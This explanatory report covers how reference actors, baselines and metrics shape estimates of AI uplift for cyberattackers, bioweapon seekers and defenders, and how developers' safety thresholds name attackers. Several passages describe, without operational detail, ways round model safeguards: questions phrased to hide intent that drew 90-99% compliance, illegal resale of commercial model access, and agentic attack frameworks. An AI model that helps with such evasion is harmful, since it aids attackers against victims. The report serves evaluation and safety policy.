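# Choosing the reference actor when measuring AI uplift for attackers and defenders

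## What uplift means and why it depends on who is helped

Uplift is the difference between what a person or group achieves with an AI system and what they achieve without it. Researchers mostly use the word when asking whether a new AI model makes it easier to do dangerous work, such as breaking into computer networks or producing a pathogen. AI companies and governments use the answers when deciding which safeguards a model needs. Uplift can also be measured for defenders, who find and fix flaws in software, and whether AI makes a network safer depends on how much it helps both attackers and defenders.

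Take a small accounting firm that hasn't installed the published fix for a known flaw in its website's software. A teenager with no training tries to break in using a search engine and free scanning tools. Suppose he would succeed against one in 200 such sites (0.5%), and against four in 200 (2%) if he also had an AI chatbot.

The teenager is the reference actor, meaning the type of person, group or organisation whose uplift someone wants to measure. His 0.5% is the baseline, which is what the reference actor achieves without the AI system under test. The search engine and the scanners make up the comparison condition, meaning the tools and information allowed in the attempt without AI. Changing any of these changes the uplift figure, even if the chatbot stays the same. A professional intruder might get into 60% of such sites without AI. If the teenager loses his search engine, his baseline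 drops, so information he could have found on the web counts as a gain from the chatbot.

Researchers do not agree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for experiments that give AI access to some people and not to others, collects the conflicting uses. RAND, an American research institute, has used the word for any gain in human performance from AI. The UK government's AI safety institute has tied it to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for one model version's improvement over another, with no human in the comparison. Researchers also disagree about "baseline." Some mean a measurement of the same people before they get the AI, and others mean a separate control group. The two differ because people improve with practice. If the teenager attacks one site alone and then a second with the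 chatbot, some of his improvement comes from the practice he got on the first.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* prefers the neutral "treatment effect" to "uplift" as its main label, because "uplift" presupposes that AI helps. The objection is fair, since AI can also hinder people. A beginner who loses an afternoon to a chatbot's bad advice has negative uplift under the definition above.

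### Enabling people, or letting them do more

An AI system can let someone do something they could not do before, or do more of what they already could. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, call the first "capability uplift", where more actors can launch sophisticated attacks, and the second "throughput uplift", where attacks gain scale and speed. For the accounting firm, capability uplift makes the teenager a threat, while throughput uplift gives the professional, who could always have got in, enough time to attack small accounting firms.

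The distinction matters for policy, and the answer has changed quickly. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now long out of date, on 50 security challenges. It solved 11, and they concluded that AI at that point mainly helped attackers work faster and make more attempts, without giving them breakthrough abilities. By June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, judged that AI as of April 2026 was enabling even people without special expertise, making offensive capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had.

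Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the gain more finely. They build the expected yearly damage from a type of attack out of four factors:

expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Enabling newcomers raises the number of attackers, and speeding up experienced attackers raises the number of attempts they make. Two other gains, in the study's terms, are "efficacy uplift", a higher chance of success, and "target uplift", the ability to go after larger and better defended victims. These factors multiply, so modest gains compound. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, expected damage quadruples, but a trial that measured only success rates would miss the increase in attempts.

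Across nine attack scenarios, Murray and colleagues found no single factor that drove the increase, and no consistent tendency for AI to help low-level attackers more or less than high-level ones. These findings are based on estimates by human experts and by language models playing experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Still, the findings are a reason not to assume that the beginner is always the attacker to worry about.

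### Four ways to state the same result

Write p0 for the success rate without the AI and p1 for the rate with it. Studies commonly state uplift in one of these forms:

- The difference in success rate, p1 − p0, in percentage points. For the teenager, 2% − 0.5% = 1.5 points.
- The ratio of success rates, p1 / p0. For the teenager, 2% / 0.5% = 4.
- The time saved, t0 − t1, where t0 and t1 are the hours that a success takes without and with the AI. Many studies give the speed-up, t0 / t1, instead.
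- The number of people newly able to succeed, N × (p1 − p0), where N is the number of people like the reference actor who would try. With 10,000 such teenagers, that is 150 people.

"AI quadruples the attacker's success" and "AI adds one and a half points" are therefore the same finding, and which one sounds right depends on what the reader is worried about. But the ratio has a limit. A success rate cannot go above 100%, so the ratio cannot go above 1 / p0, where p0 is the success rate without AI. The handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical trials, gives the example of a 66% baseline, where no treatment can show a ratio above 1.5. An attacker who starts at 0.5% can quadruple his success rate and still fail 98 times in 100. The professional intruder starts at 60%, so his ratio cannot go above 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67, even with a perfect AI that adds 40 points to his success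 rate.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, nevertheless want the ratio as the main measure of harmful uplift. They define such uplift as the gain beyond what conventional tools already allow, and write it as U, human performance with AI divided by human performance alone. Their case is that a ratio is easy to grasp and has no units, which lets people compare studies that scored quite different things. The difficulty is that two equal ratios can mean very different things at different baselines, and Cochrane warns that nobody can interpret a ratio's importance without knowing the baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest planning trials around the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and offer U ≥ 5 as an example. For success rates, any actor with a baseline above 20% can never reach that figure. A safety test built on it would pass every possible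 model as far as the professional is concerned. (The limit disappears for quantities without a maximum, such as sites attacked per week.)

A high ratio also depends on who was in the study. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Those with access to several language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. If that figure is a plain ratio of accuracies, the internet-only group must have got less than about 24% of answers right, since 1 / 4.16 is 0.24. Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with AI did better than experts without it on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. That result compares two different kinds of people, so it doesn't show how much the same models would have helped the experts.

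Ratios become infinite when the baseline is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as useful, a "novel-capability flag" for an AI that turns a harmless person into a threat. That works if the true baseline is zero, but a small control group can have no successes even when the true baseline is higher. Suppose 0 of 80 people succeed without AI and 4 of 80 succeed with it. The ratio is infinite, but it is 9 under the usual correction that Cochrane describes, which adds one half to each count. The difference is 5 points either way, which is one reason to report it alongside the ratio.

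Absolute differences can also mislead. Cochrane notes that an increase of two percentage points may be trivial from 58% to 60% but important from 1% to 3%. In *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios*, Chao, Wu and colleagues endorse the standard advice to report both the relative and the absolute figure.

Average time saved can mislead because only people who finish have a finishing time. Suppose AI cuts a professional's time from 10 hours to 6 and lets a beginner who would otherwise have given up finish in 30. The average time among finishers rises from 10 hours to 18, even though AI helped both people. The number of people newly able to do the task is probably closest to what governments want to know, but it depends on how many people would try, which a trial can't measure.

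Published studies mix these forms. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, tabulates earlier human trials. One trial reports ratios of 2.53 and 1.70 for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were released together. Another compares average scores and finds no significant difference. Readers need the underlying baselines to put these results on one scale.

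### Floors, ceilings and skill-levelling

A trial can miss real uplift when the task is too hard or too easy for its participants. A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that almost nobody succeeds. If AI triples a success rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, the expected number of successes in a trial with 80 people per group is 0.08 without AI and 0.24 with it, and there is about a 73% chance that nobody in either group succeeds. A ceiling effect occurs when participants succeed almost every time without AI. If experts already succeed 97% of the time, AI can raise their success rate by at most 3 percentage points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of experts on tasks they do almost perfectly, where a null result is not evidence that the AI would fail to help non-experts.

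Skill-levelling is a pattern in which less skilled people gain more from AI than more skilled people. If AI raises beginners' success rate from 10% to 30% and experts' from 70% to 75%, the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 45. The evidence on whether this happens in security work is mixed. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAND trial in which novices gained 18 points and technical participants gained 5 on the easiest task, while nearly everyone failed the harder ones. Most of the trial's results were not statistically significant.

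The opposite pattern appeared in a hacking competition run by Hack The Box, a security training company. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports on 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents (systems that run tools and take many steps on their own towards a goal). AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many challenges as human-only teams. Among elite teams the figure reached 4.1, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. This evidence deserves less weight than a randomised trial because it is a vendor's data from a contest, and teams that use agents may differ in other ways from teams that do not.

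Both findings could partly reflect the choice of tasks. On easy tasks, experts already score near the maximum, so only beginners have much room to improve, and the result looks like skill-levelling. Beginners score near zero on hard tasks whatever tools they have, and only experts can use the AI's help to finish the job. The choice of measure can also reverse the pattern. If beginners go from 2% to 6% and experts from 50% to 70%, beginners gain more by ratio (3 against 1.4), but experts gain more by difference (20 percentage points against 4). Readers can check a claim that AI "helps novices most" only if they know both groups' baselines and the measure used.

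### Why attack and defence are hard to compare

Suppose the accounting firm's bookkeeper also looks after its computers. The teenager needs only one way in, so the bookkeeper has to close all of them. If there are 100 possible openings and she closes each with 99% reliability, independently of the others, the chance that at least one stays open is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An AI tool that raises her reliability to 99.5% cuts that chance to about 39%. But the difference in her success rate on each opening is only half a percentage point, and the ratio is 1.005, so by either measure the tool looks worthless.

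The ratio depends partly on which event is counted. If the event is a missed opening, her rate halves, from 1% to 0.5%. Cochrane notes that switching between counting successes and counting failures can change a ratio substantially, and suggests counting whichever is rarer as a rule of thumb. That usually means counting failures for a competent defender and successes for a weak attacker.

The asymmetry sometimes favours the defender. Gaining access is usually only the start of an attack chain, the sequence of steps from first access to the attacker's goal. An intruder who needs five steps and has an 80% chance of completing each will complete the chain only 33% of the time, and a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one step. So how much a gain on a single task affects security, on either side, depends on where the task fits in the contest between them.

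Skills and budgets also differ. Defenders are often not security specialists. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a trial of AI help with repairing vulnerable code, recruits general freelance developers because it studies programmers under time pressure who may lack formal security training. They are a sensible reference actor for that question, but a poor guide to how much a bank's security team would gain. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that defenders may become unable to afford the best AI across their whole attack surface (every point where an intruder could try to get in), while attackers can still afford to use it against one part.

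A reader therefore has to identify both the attacker and the defender before interpreting any uplift number. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for a single claim, which states the population, the AI access, the size of the change, the outcome, what the comparison group had, and the period. Security comparisons need one claim for each actor. For the accounting firm, the attacker is an untrained teenager with a search engine and free scanners, trying to get into an unpatched site. The defender is a bookkeeper with no security training and an hour a week, trying to keep 100 openings closed. A report that covers only the teenager cannot show whether the firm is safer.

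## Specifying the attacker by skill, resources and aims

The phrase "an untrained teenager with a search engine and free scanners" rules out a spy, but two research teams could still test very different people under it. One might give its participants an afternoon and an ordinary chatbot, while another might give them a month and an AI agent that has no safety restrictions. AI companies' safety thresholds, which often name an attacker in a few words, leave similar room for interpretation. A usable specification needs eight fields:

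- Skill, stated as the tasks that the attacker can do unaided. Without it, one study's "novices" may be computer science students and another's may be people who have never typed a command, and readers will compare uplift figures that aren't comparable.
- Money available for the operation. Without a budget, nobody can tell whether the attacker could afford the amount of AI use that a test allowed.
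- Time. Suppose an intruder needs 30 hours for a job without AI and six with it. In a trial that stops after eight hours he fails without AI and succeeds with it, so the trial shows a new ability when all he gained was 24 hours.
- Staff. A criminal gang may have one member who writes malicious software (malware) and another who negotiates ransoms. A trial of people working alone will count as uplift some help that a gang member could have got from a colleague.
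- Access to models, including whether their safeguards are on. Without it, a test of an unrestricted model may end up as evidence about people who could never use one.
- Infrastructure, such as servers, stolen passwords or an existing foothold in the victim's network. A flawless scam email is worth little to someone who has no way to send it to 100,000 people.
- Target. Someone with a 0.5% chance at each of 1,000 interchangeable websites can expect to get into about five. Someone who needs one particular website will almost certainly fail. A success rate per website doesn't distinguish them.
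- Tolerance of being caught. A fast tool that sets off alarms may suit a hacktivist, who attacks for a political cause and often wants attention. A spy who has to stay hidden for a year has failed once the alarm goes off, so a trial that scores only speed will overstate his uplift.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows why money and model access need separate fields. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, working on their own, took over a simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost was $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with the older GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, a teenager with $1,000 could pay for five runs. But AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, which the teenager could not do. The network also had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an intrusion, so the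 result is a poor guide to how well the models would serve attackers who need to stay hidden. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### NCSC's three groups of attackers

In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which forecast how much AI would help three groups of attackers over the next two years. Top states are well resourced and highly skilled in both AI and cyber operations. A middle group of other capable states, companies that sell to states, and organised crime has the skills but faces some limits on resources. Novices have little skill or money, and include opportunistic criminals, hacktivists and the less skilled hackers for hire. NCSC rates the intent of the top states and the middle group as high, and that of the novices as opportunistic. The numbers in the table below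 give each label's place in NCSC's key, from 1 for the smallest gain to 4 for the largest.

| Stage of the attack | Top states | Middle group | Novices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | 2 (moderate) | 2 (moderate) | 3 (uplift) |
| Social engineering, phishing and passwords | 3 (uplift) | 3 (uplift) | 4 (significant, from low base) |
| Tools such as malware and exploits | No number ("realistic possibility" of uplift) | 1 (minimal) | 2 (moderate, from low base) |
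| Lateral movement | 1 (minimal) | 1 (minimal) | None |
| Exfiltration | 3 (uplift) | 3 (uplift) | 3 (uplift) |

NCSC's own table has only labels, without numbers, and its key ranks "moderate uplift" below "uplift". Readers can easily miss this, because "uplift" alone could mean any gain. A reader who takes "moderate uplift" as the larger gain will conclude that AI helps states more than novices with reconnaissance, when NCSC judged the opposite. The assessment's text departs from the key, forecasting "moderate" uplift in social engineering and exfiltration for capable states and most companies that sell to them, where the table has "uplift".

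Novices gain more from AI than other attackers do in reconnaissance, which means researching a target to find possible ways in. States presumably gain less because they already have people to do this work.

Novices also gain most in social engineering, which means manipulating people into doing what the attacker wants. Generative AI can write a convincing lure without the spelling and grammar mistakes that often reveal phishing. The qualifier "from low base" means that novices start out bad at it, so a large improvement can still leave them behind everyone else. If AI quadruples a novice's phishing success rate from 1% to 4%, he still does far worse than a criminal gang that manages 20% without AI. NCSC gives no baselines and doesn't say whether its labels describe ratios or differences.

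The row for tools is the hardest to interpret. Novices get moderate uplift and the middle group minimal uplift, but the entry for top states is "realistic possibility", a term UK intelligence analysts use for a likelihood of roughly 40 to 50%. Top states might therefore gain more than novices or might gain nothing. NCSC reasoned that AI could generate malware that evades security filters only if someone trained it on good exploit data (an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw), and that some top states may have enough such data. The row also seems inconsistent with the assessment's text, where NCSC expects any limited uplift in malware and exploit development to go to attackers who are already capable. Perhaps the phrase "from low base" explains the difference, since a novice who had no working malware gains something from a crude program that would be useless to a gang.

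Novices get no uplift in lateral movement (spreading from the first compromised computer to others on the network), less than any other group. This limits how much their gains at other stages of an attack help them. If a novice gets into 1% of the networks he attacks and can spread through 2% of those, he completes 0.02% of his attacks. Quadrupling his success at getting in raises that to only 0.08%. Novices would then hijack many more accounts but deeply compromise few networks, which fits NCSC's forecast that they would compromise more devices and accounts.

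Novices gain the most of any group in reconnaissance and social engineering and the least in lateral movement, while all groups gain equally in exfiltration (copying data out of the victim's network). The ranking for tools depends on how much top states gain, which is uncertain. These are analysts' judgements based on classified intelligence, industry knowledge and published material, not on trials.

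### How the forecasts changed

NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, separates attackers largely by their access to models and has no table of this kind. Only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term. Most other groups would use or repurpose commercial and open-source models. Novices would get much of their help from skilled criminals who work around the safeguards on commercial models and sell the resulting tools as a service. NCSC again described the novices' gain as coming "from a low base", and expected it in opportunistic information gathering and disruption.

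In 2024 NCSC expected AI to help attackers mainly with social engineering, where novices had the most to gain. A year later it expected the most significant development to be AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of software flaws. That favours skilled attackers, especially those who can adapt or build a model to find zero-days (flaws with no fix yet).

NCSC also thought it unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027, and said skilled people would need to stay involved. AISI's test casts some doubt on that forecast, but it used a small simulated network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Help Net Security reports that NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened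 organisation.

In November 2026, NCSC published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which covers current trends and projections to 2028, and an annual review that also contains forecasts for 2028. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that NCSC considers it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by then. NCSC also named China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and judged it highly likely that China intends to. The forecast for criminals concerns ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, NCSC thinks it highly likely that financially motivated hackers will use AI-powered malware against the UK's power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028.

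In 2024, NCSC forecast only minimal uplift in tools for organised crime. The forecast for 2028 looks sharply different, and some of that change is probably real, but the later forecast is about whether criminals will use AI-powered malware, not how much they will gain from it. A gang might use AI to write a program it would otherwise have bought, saving only the purchase price. To estimate uplift from use, researchers still need a baseline for what criminals could do without AI.

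In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the annual review, NCSC thinks AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If so, the target in an old specification may remain usable after the entries for time, staff and model access are out of date.

### RAND's five levels

NCSC's groups have no figures for staff, time or money. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues on preventing the theft of advanced AI models, includes some. It grades attacks by five operational capability levels, OC1 to OC5, and its figures are rough guides to the most that an operation at each level could use.

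| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Already in place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional making an opportunistic attack | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | 10 | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| OC4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
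| OC5 | Top state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

An OC2 attacker differs from an OC1 attacker in having professional competence, weeks to work and some equipment of their own. At OC3, the lone professional is replaced by an experienced team with 100 times the budget. Insiders are the exception, because they are dangerous for the access they already have. An OC4 attacker has advantages that criminals can't easily buy, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications, and adds specialists in human intelligence and physical operations to the hackers. OC5 operations have higher priority than OC4 operations and use greater expertise, which may be years ahead of anything public. The levels describe operations rather than organisations, so the same agency can run an OC4 operation against one target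 and an OC5 operation against another.

Most of NCSC's novices fit RAND's OC1, and some fit OC2. NCSC's middle group spans OC3 and part of OC4, so its table lists "organised crime" and "capable state" in the same column, although RAND would put them at different levels.

RAND's levels are a good starting point, but they don't cover all eight fields. They have no separate entry for the attacker's access to AI models or tolerance of being caught, and the target is always an AI company's model. The levels are also based on the assumption that skill, staff, time and money rise together, which AI weakens. A teenager whose AI agent works overnight has more labour available than OC1 allows for, but still has an amateur's skill and budget.

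### Whether the attacker would use the tool

A complete specification of an attacker can still describe someone who would never use the AI system under test. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that capability tests mislead for this reason. Assessing a risk normally means identifying a hazard and estimating how often it will occur and how much harm it will do. A test that shows a model can perform an attack identifies the hazard but provides only part of the frequency estimate. Frequency also depends on whether attackers adopt the tool, and the amount of harm depends on which attackers do.

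Different attackers are expected to adopt AI for different reasons. Criminals after money want lower costs. Both criminals and politically motivated attackers want to hit many victims at once. Inexperienced opportunists need a tool that requires little expertise. Attackers are also more likely to adopt a tool that evades defences at least as well as their existing methods.

Phishing is Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example. The FBI did not see a notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write emails cheaply, in bulk and without obvious mistakes. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that tracks such attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a free supplier of web domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what held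 phishers back. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing a model's emails are measures the wrong skill for those scammers.

The inference about bottlenecks is plausible, but the phishing counts are weak evidence against uplift. They don't show whether each email became more effective, or whether novices sent more while others sent fewer. NCSC's forecast of significant uplift for novices in social engineering could be right even if the total stayed the same. Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves allow that adoption might simply be gradual.

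Lukošiūtė and Swanda also ran a capability test to show how far its results could diverge from a judgement of risk. They wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot, mostly phrased to hide any bad intent, and gave them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with 90 to 99% of the requests and answered 33 to 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as moderate, because this kind of help speeds up people who already know what to ask but doesn't cut costs much or let a complete novice carry out a whole attack. That rating is their own judgement, since they did not observe any attackers using the models.

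Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become threatening. A tool that attackers ignore today may become practical after a small change in cost or convenience, and broad capability testing gives early warning. The two reply that researchers still have to set priorities. They also say that freely available tools for automating parts of an attack would raise the risk considerably.

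By late 2026 attackers had such tools. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors reported incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI models plan an attack, run hacking tools and adapt to the results. Developers had built these frameworks to test defences, but attackers were combining them with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* adds that the security firm Infrawatch had found 8,105 host computers running such frameworks. Legitimate security testers use the same tools, so this figure is not a count of attackers.

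This evidence supports the adoption factors fairly well. The frameworks were cheap, worked at scale and were easy to get, and attackers adopted them. It is also evidence against reading the low adoption of 2023 as a sign that adoption would stay low. Novelty also matters less than one might think, because the attackers exploited old weaknesses such as leaked passwords and badly configured systems.

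It doesn't establish who gained. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that NCSC said the frameworks gave attackers no capability that was unavailable to ordinary threat actors. In June, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues had judged that AI agents were putting offensive capabilities within reach of novices. Both can be right, because an ordinary threat actor already knows how to find and use a leaked password, and a complete beginner may not. To tell whether the frameworks made people faster or gave them abilities they had lacked, NCSC would have to know how skilled the people running them were. Individual incidents may not help much either. The UK prime minister said that a November 2026 attack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to be AI-enabled, but the government had not disclosed who was responsible, so nobody outside the investigation could specify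 the attacker's skill, resources or aims.

### Two completed specifications

The specifications below use all eight fields, with model access as of late 2026. The figures are illustrative. The novice fits within OC1, and the criminal group falls between OC2 and OC3.

| Field | Novice | Criminal group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | Can install software and follow a written guide. Cannot write an exploit or spread through a network | Can break into company networks, spread through them and deploy ransomware. Cannot find new flaws in well-tested software |
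| Money | $500 | $200,000 |
| Time | 40 hours over one month | Three months, full time |
| Staff | Works alone | Six people, including a malware developer and a ransom negotiator |
| Access to models | A consumer chatbot with safeguards on, and a free attack framework running a cheap open model | Open models on rented hardware, and illegally resold access to commercial models |
| Infrastructure | A laptop and a home internet connection | Rented servers, working ransomware and a stock of stolen passwords |
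| Target | Any small firm's website with a known, unpatched flaw. Success means controlling the site | Any company able to pay a $1 million ransom. Success means locking enough systems to demand it |
| Tolerance of being caught | Takes few precautions, but would stop after a visit from the police | Must stay hidden until the ransomware runs, then announces itself. Lives where arrest is unlikely |

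These two attackers could get very different value from the same AI system. An agent that finds unpatched websites quickly but sets off alarms could help the novice a great deal. The criminal group could use it to choose victims, but would hesitate to run it inside a network before the ransomware was ready.

The specifications also stop being independent if the group starts selling its tools, as NCSC expects skilled criminals to do. A novice who spends his $500 on a month's access has the group's malware and servers but still can't spread through a network unaided. He needs a third specification, because a trial of the novice in the table would leave out the help he can buy, and a trial of the criminal group would overstate his skills.

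## Safety thresholds that name an attacker

AI developers publish safety policies that commit them to extra safeguards once a model would give a certain kind of person a certain kind of help. The choice of person determines when the safeguards start. Suppose a company's spring model raises a trained biologist's chance of completing a dangerous task from 20% to 40% but leaves a beginner at 0%, and its autumn model brings the beginner up to 20%. The safeguards start in spring if the policy is about biologists, but in autumn if it is about beginners. In the second case, biologists can use the spring model for six months without the extra safeguards.

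### The current wording

The table summarises the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4, effective 8 July) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025, version 2). The Google entry comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has tabulated its members' cyber thresholds. The Forum printed that entry without a company name, but its place between Anthropic and Meta in an alphabetical list suggests that it is Google's. The labels CB-1 and CB-2 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes on each new model's abilities and risks.

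| Threshold | Actor named | Help that counts | Comparison assumed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, non-novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | People "with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help to create or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None stated |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | A "well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Standing in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that the team can get from design to deployment | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
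| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables the novice to create known threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enabling the expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or producing a biological threat without human intervention | None stated |
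| OpenAI, cyber, High | None | Removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | None stated |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | None | Developing working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carrying out novel attacks from only a high-level goal | None stated |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | None | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | None stated |

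Anthropic and OpenAI chose nearly the same reference actor for their thresholds on known weapons. OpenAI's "novice" has some relevant training, so even if a trial finds that complete beginners gain little from a model, the model could still meet either company's threshold.

The comparisons differ more. OpenAI measures its novice against the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT, so everything that chatbots have added since then counts as uplift. Suppose a novice's chance of success is 2% with those tools, 3% with the best AI of 2023 and 6% with a new model. The new model triples the novice's chance relative to the 2021 tools but only doubles it relative to the best AI of 2023. Anthropic used to state a comparison for its lower threshold too. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 version, quotes that threshold as describing potential attackers with "2023-level online resources", funding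 and up to a year, but no initial expertise. The 2026 wording of CB-1 still specifies the attacker's skill but no longer specifies the funding, the time or the comparison, so two careful evaluators could reach different conclusions about the same model.

In cybersecurity, neither OpenAI nor Google names an attacker. Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, has no cyber threshold, though the Forum's table still has an Anthropic entry on "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Other Forum members do name an attacker. Amazon's threshold concerns a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations, and counts only help beyond what other public research and tools provide. Microsoft's top level covers two attackers: a low-skilled one who could exploit major vulnerabilities and a well-resourced expert who could develop novel strategies against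 hardened targets.

The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' cyber thresholds mostly cover AI that lets non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks and AI that attacks without a human. Most frameworks leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although the Forum grants that these may be able to do the most harm. It suggests that this is because such groups may get less immediate value from AI and may pay more attention to international norms. The first reason is plausible for tasks that their staff already do well, but the second is weak, at least for states that already run destructive operations.

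The focus on novices also fits badly with the severity of harm required. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To cause $200 billion in damage, 10,000 novice hackers would each have to cause $20 million. One novice with a working biological weapon might cause severe harm alone. That may be why biological thresholds name a novice while OpenAI's cyber thresholds focus on automation and scale. The Forum leaves open whether a cyber threshold should be based on the sum of small gains across many novices or on one actor's ability to carry out a single large attack.

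### Mythos 5 and the two weapons thresholds

Anthropic first applied its "ASL-3" safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous content, to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, in internal tests the model had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models. The evidence therefore concerned roughly the kind of person the threshold described.

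*CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessments, describes Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, as likely to have crossed CB-1, partly because its specific, actionable information saves even experts substantial time. But experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so the time they save doesn't establish that a science graduate, the kind of attacker CB-1 names, could complete the work. The inference is still reasonable as a precaution, since a model that is useful to experts probably has much of the knowledge that a graduate lacks.

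In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors without safeguards. It also judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, which appears to contradict the first judgement because the reference actor for CB-2 is a well-resourced team.

The definition of CB-2 reconciles them. Suppose a funded team has to complete ten steps. Its staff can do eight, but the other two need a specialist it can't recruit. A model that halves the time for the eight steps might save a year, which is significant uplift by any ordinary standard, but the team still can't finish, so the model is below the threshold. A model that supplied the two missing steps would be above it, even if it was useless for the other eight.

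CB-2 covers capability uplift but not throughput uplift, in Rodriguez and colleagues' terms. This makes sense if scarce expertise is "the primary barrier" to novel weapons, as Anthropic assumes in its definition. It works less well for a team that already has the specialist it needs but is short of time. A model could bring such a team much closer to a weapon without crossing CB-2.

Anthropic has also changed the reference actor. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. By early 2026 the threshold referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents. The current definition took effect on 26 May 2026, a few weeks at most before the Mythos 5 card. Anthropic describes the change as a revision "to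 better track the threat model of concern", but ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic elsewhere called it a clarification.

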